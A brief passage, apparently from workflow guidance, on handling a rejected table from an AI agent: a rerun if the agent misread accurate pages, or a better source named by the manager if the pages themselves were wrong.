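What to do with a rejected table depends on the kind of error. If the agent misread accurate pages, a second run or a different agent may well do better. If the pages were wrong, the manager should name a better source for the failed columns before another run.
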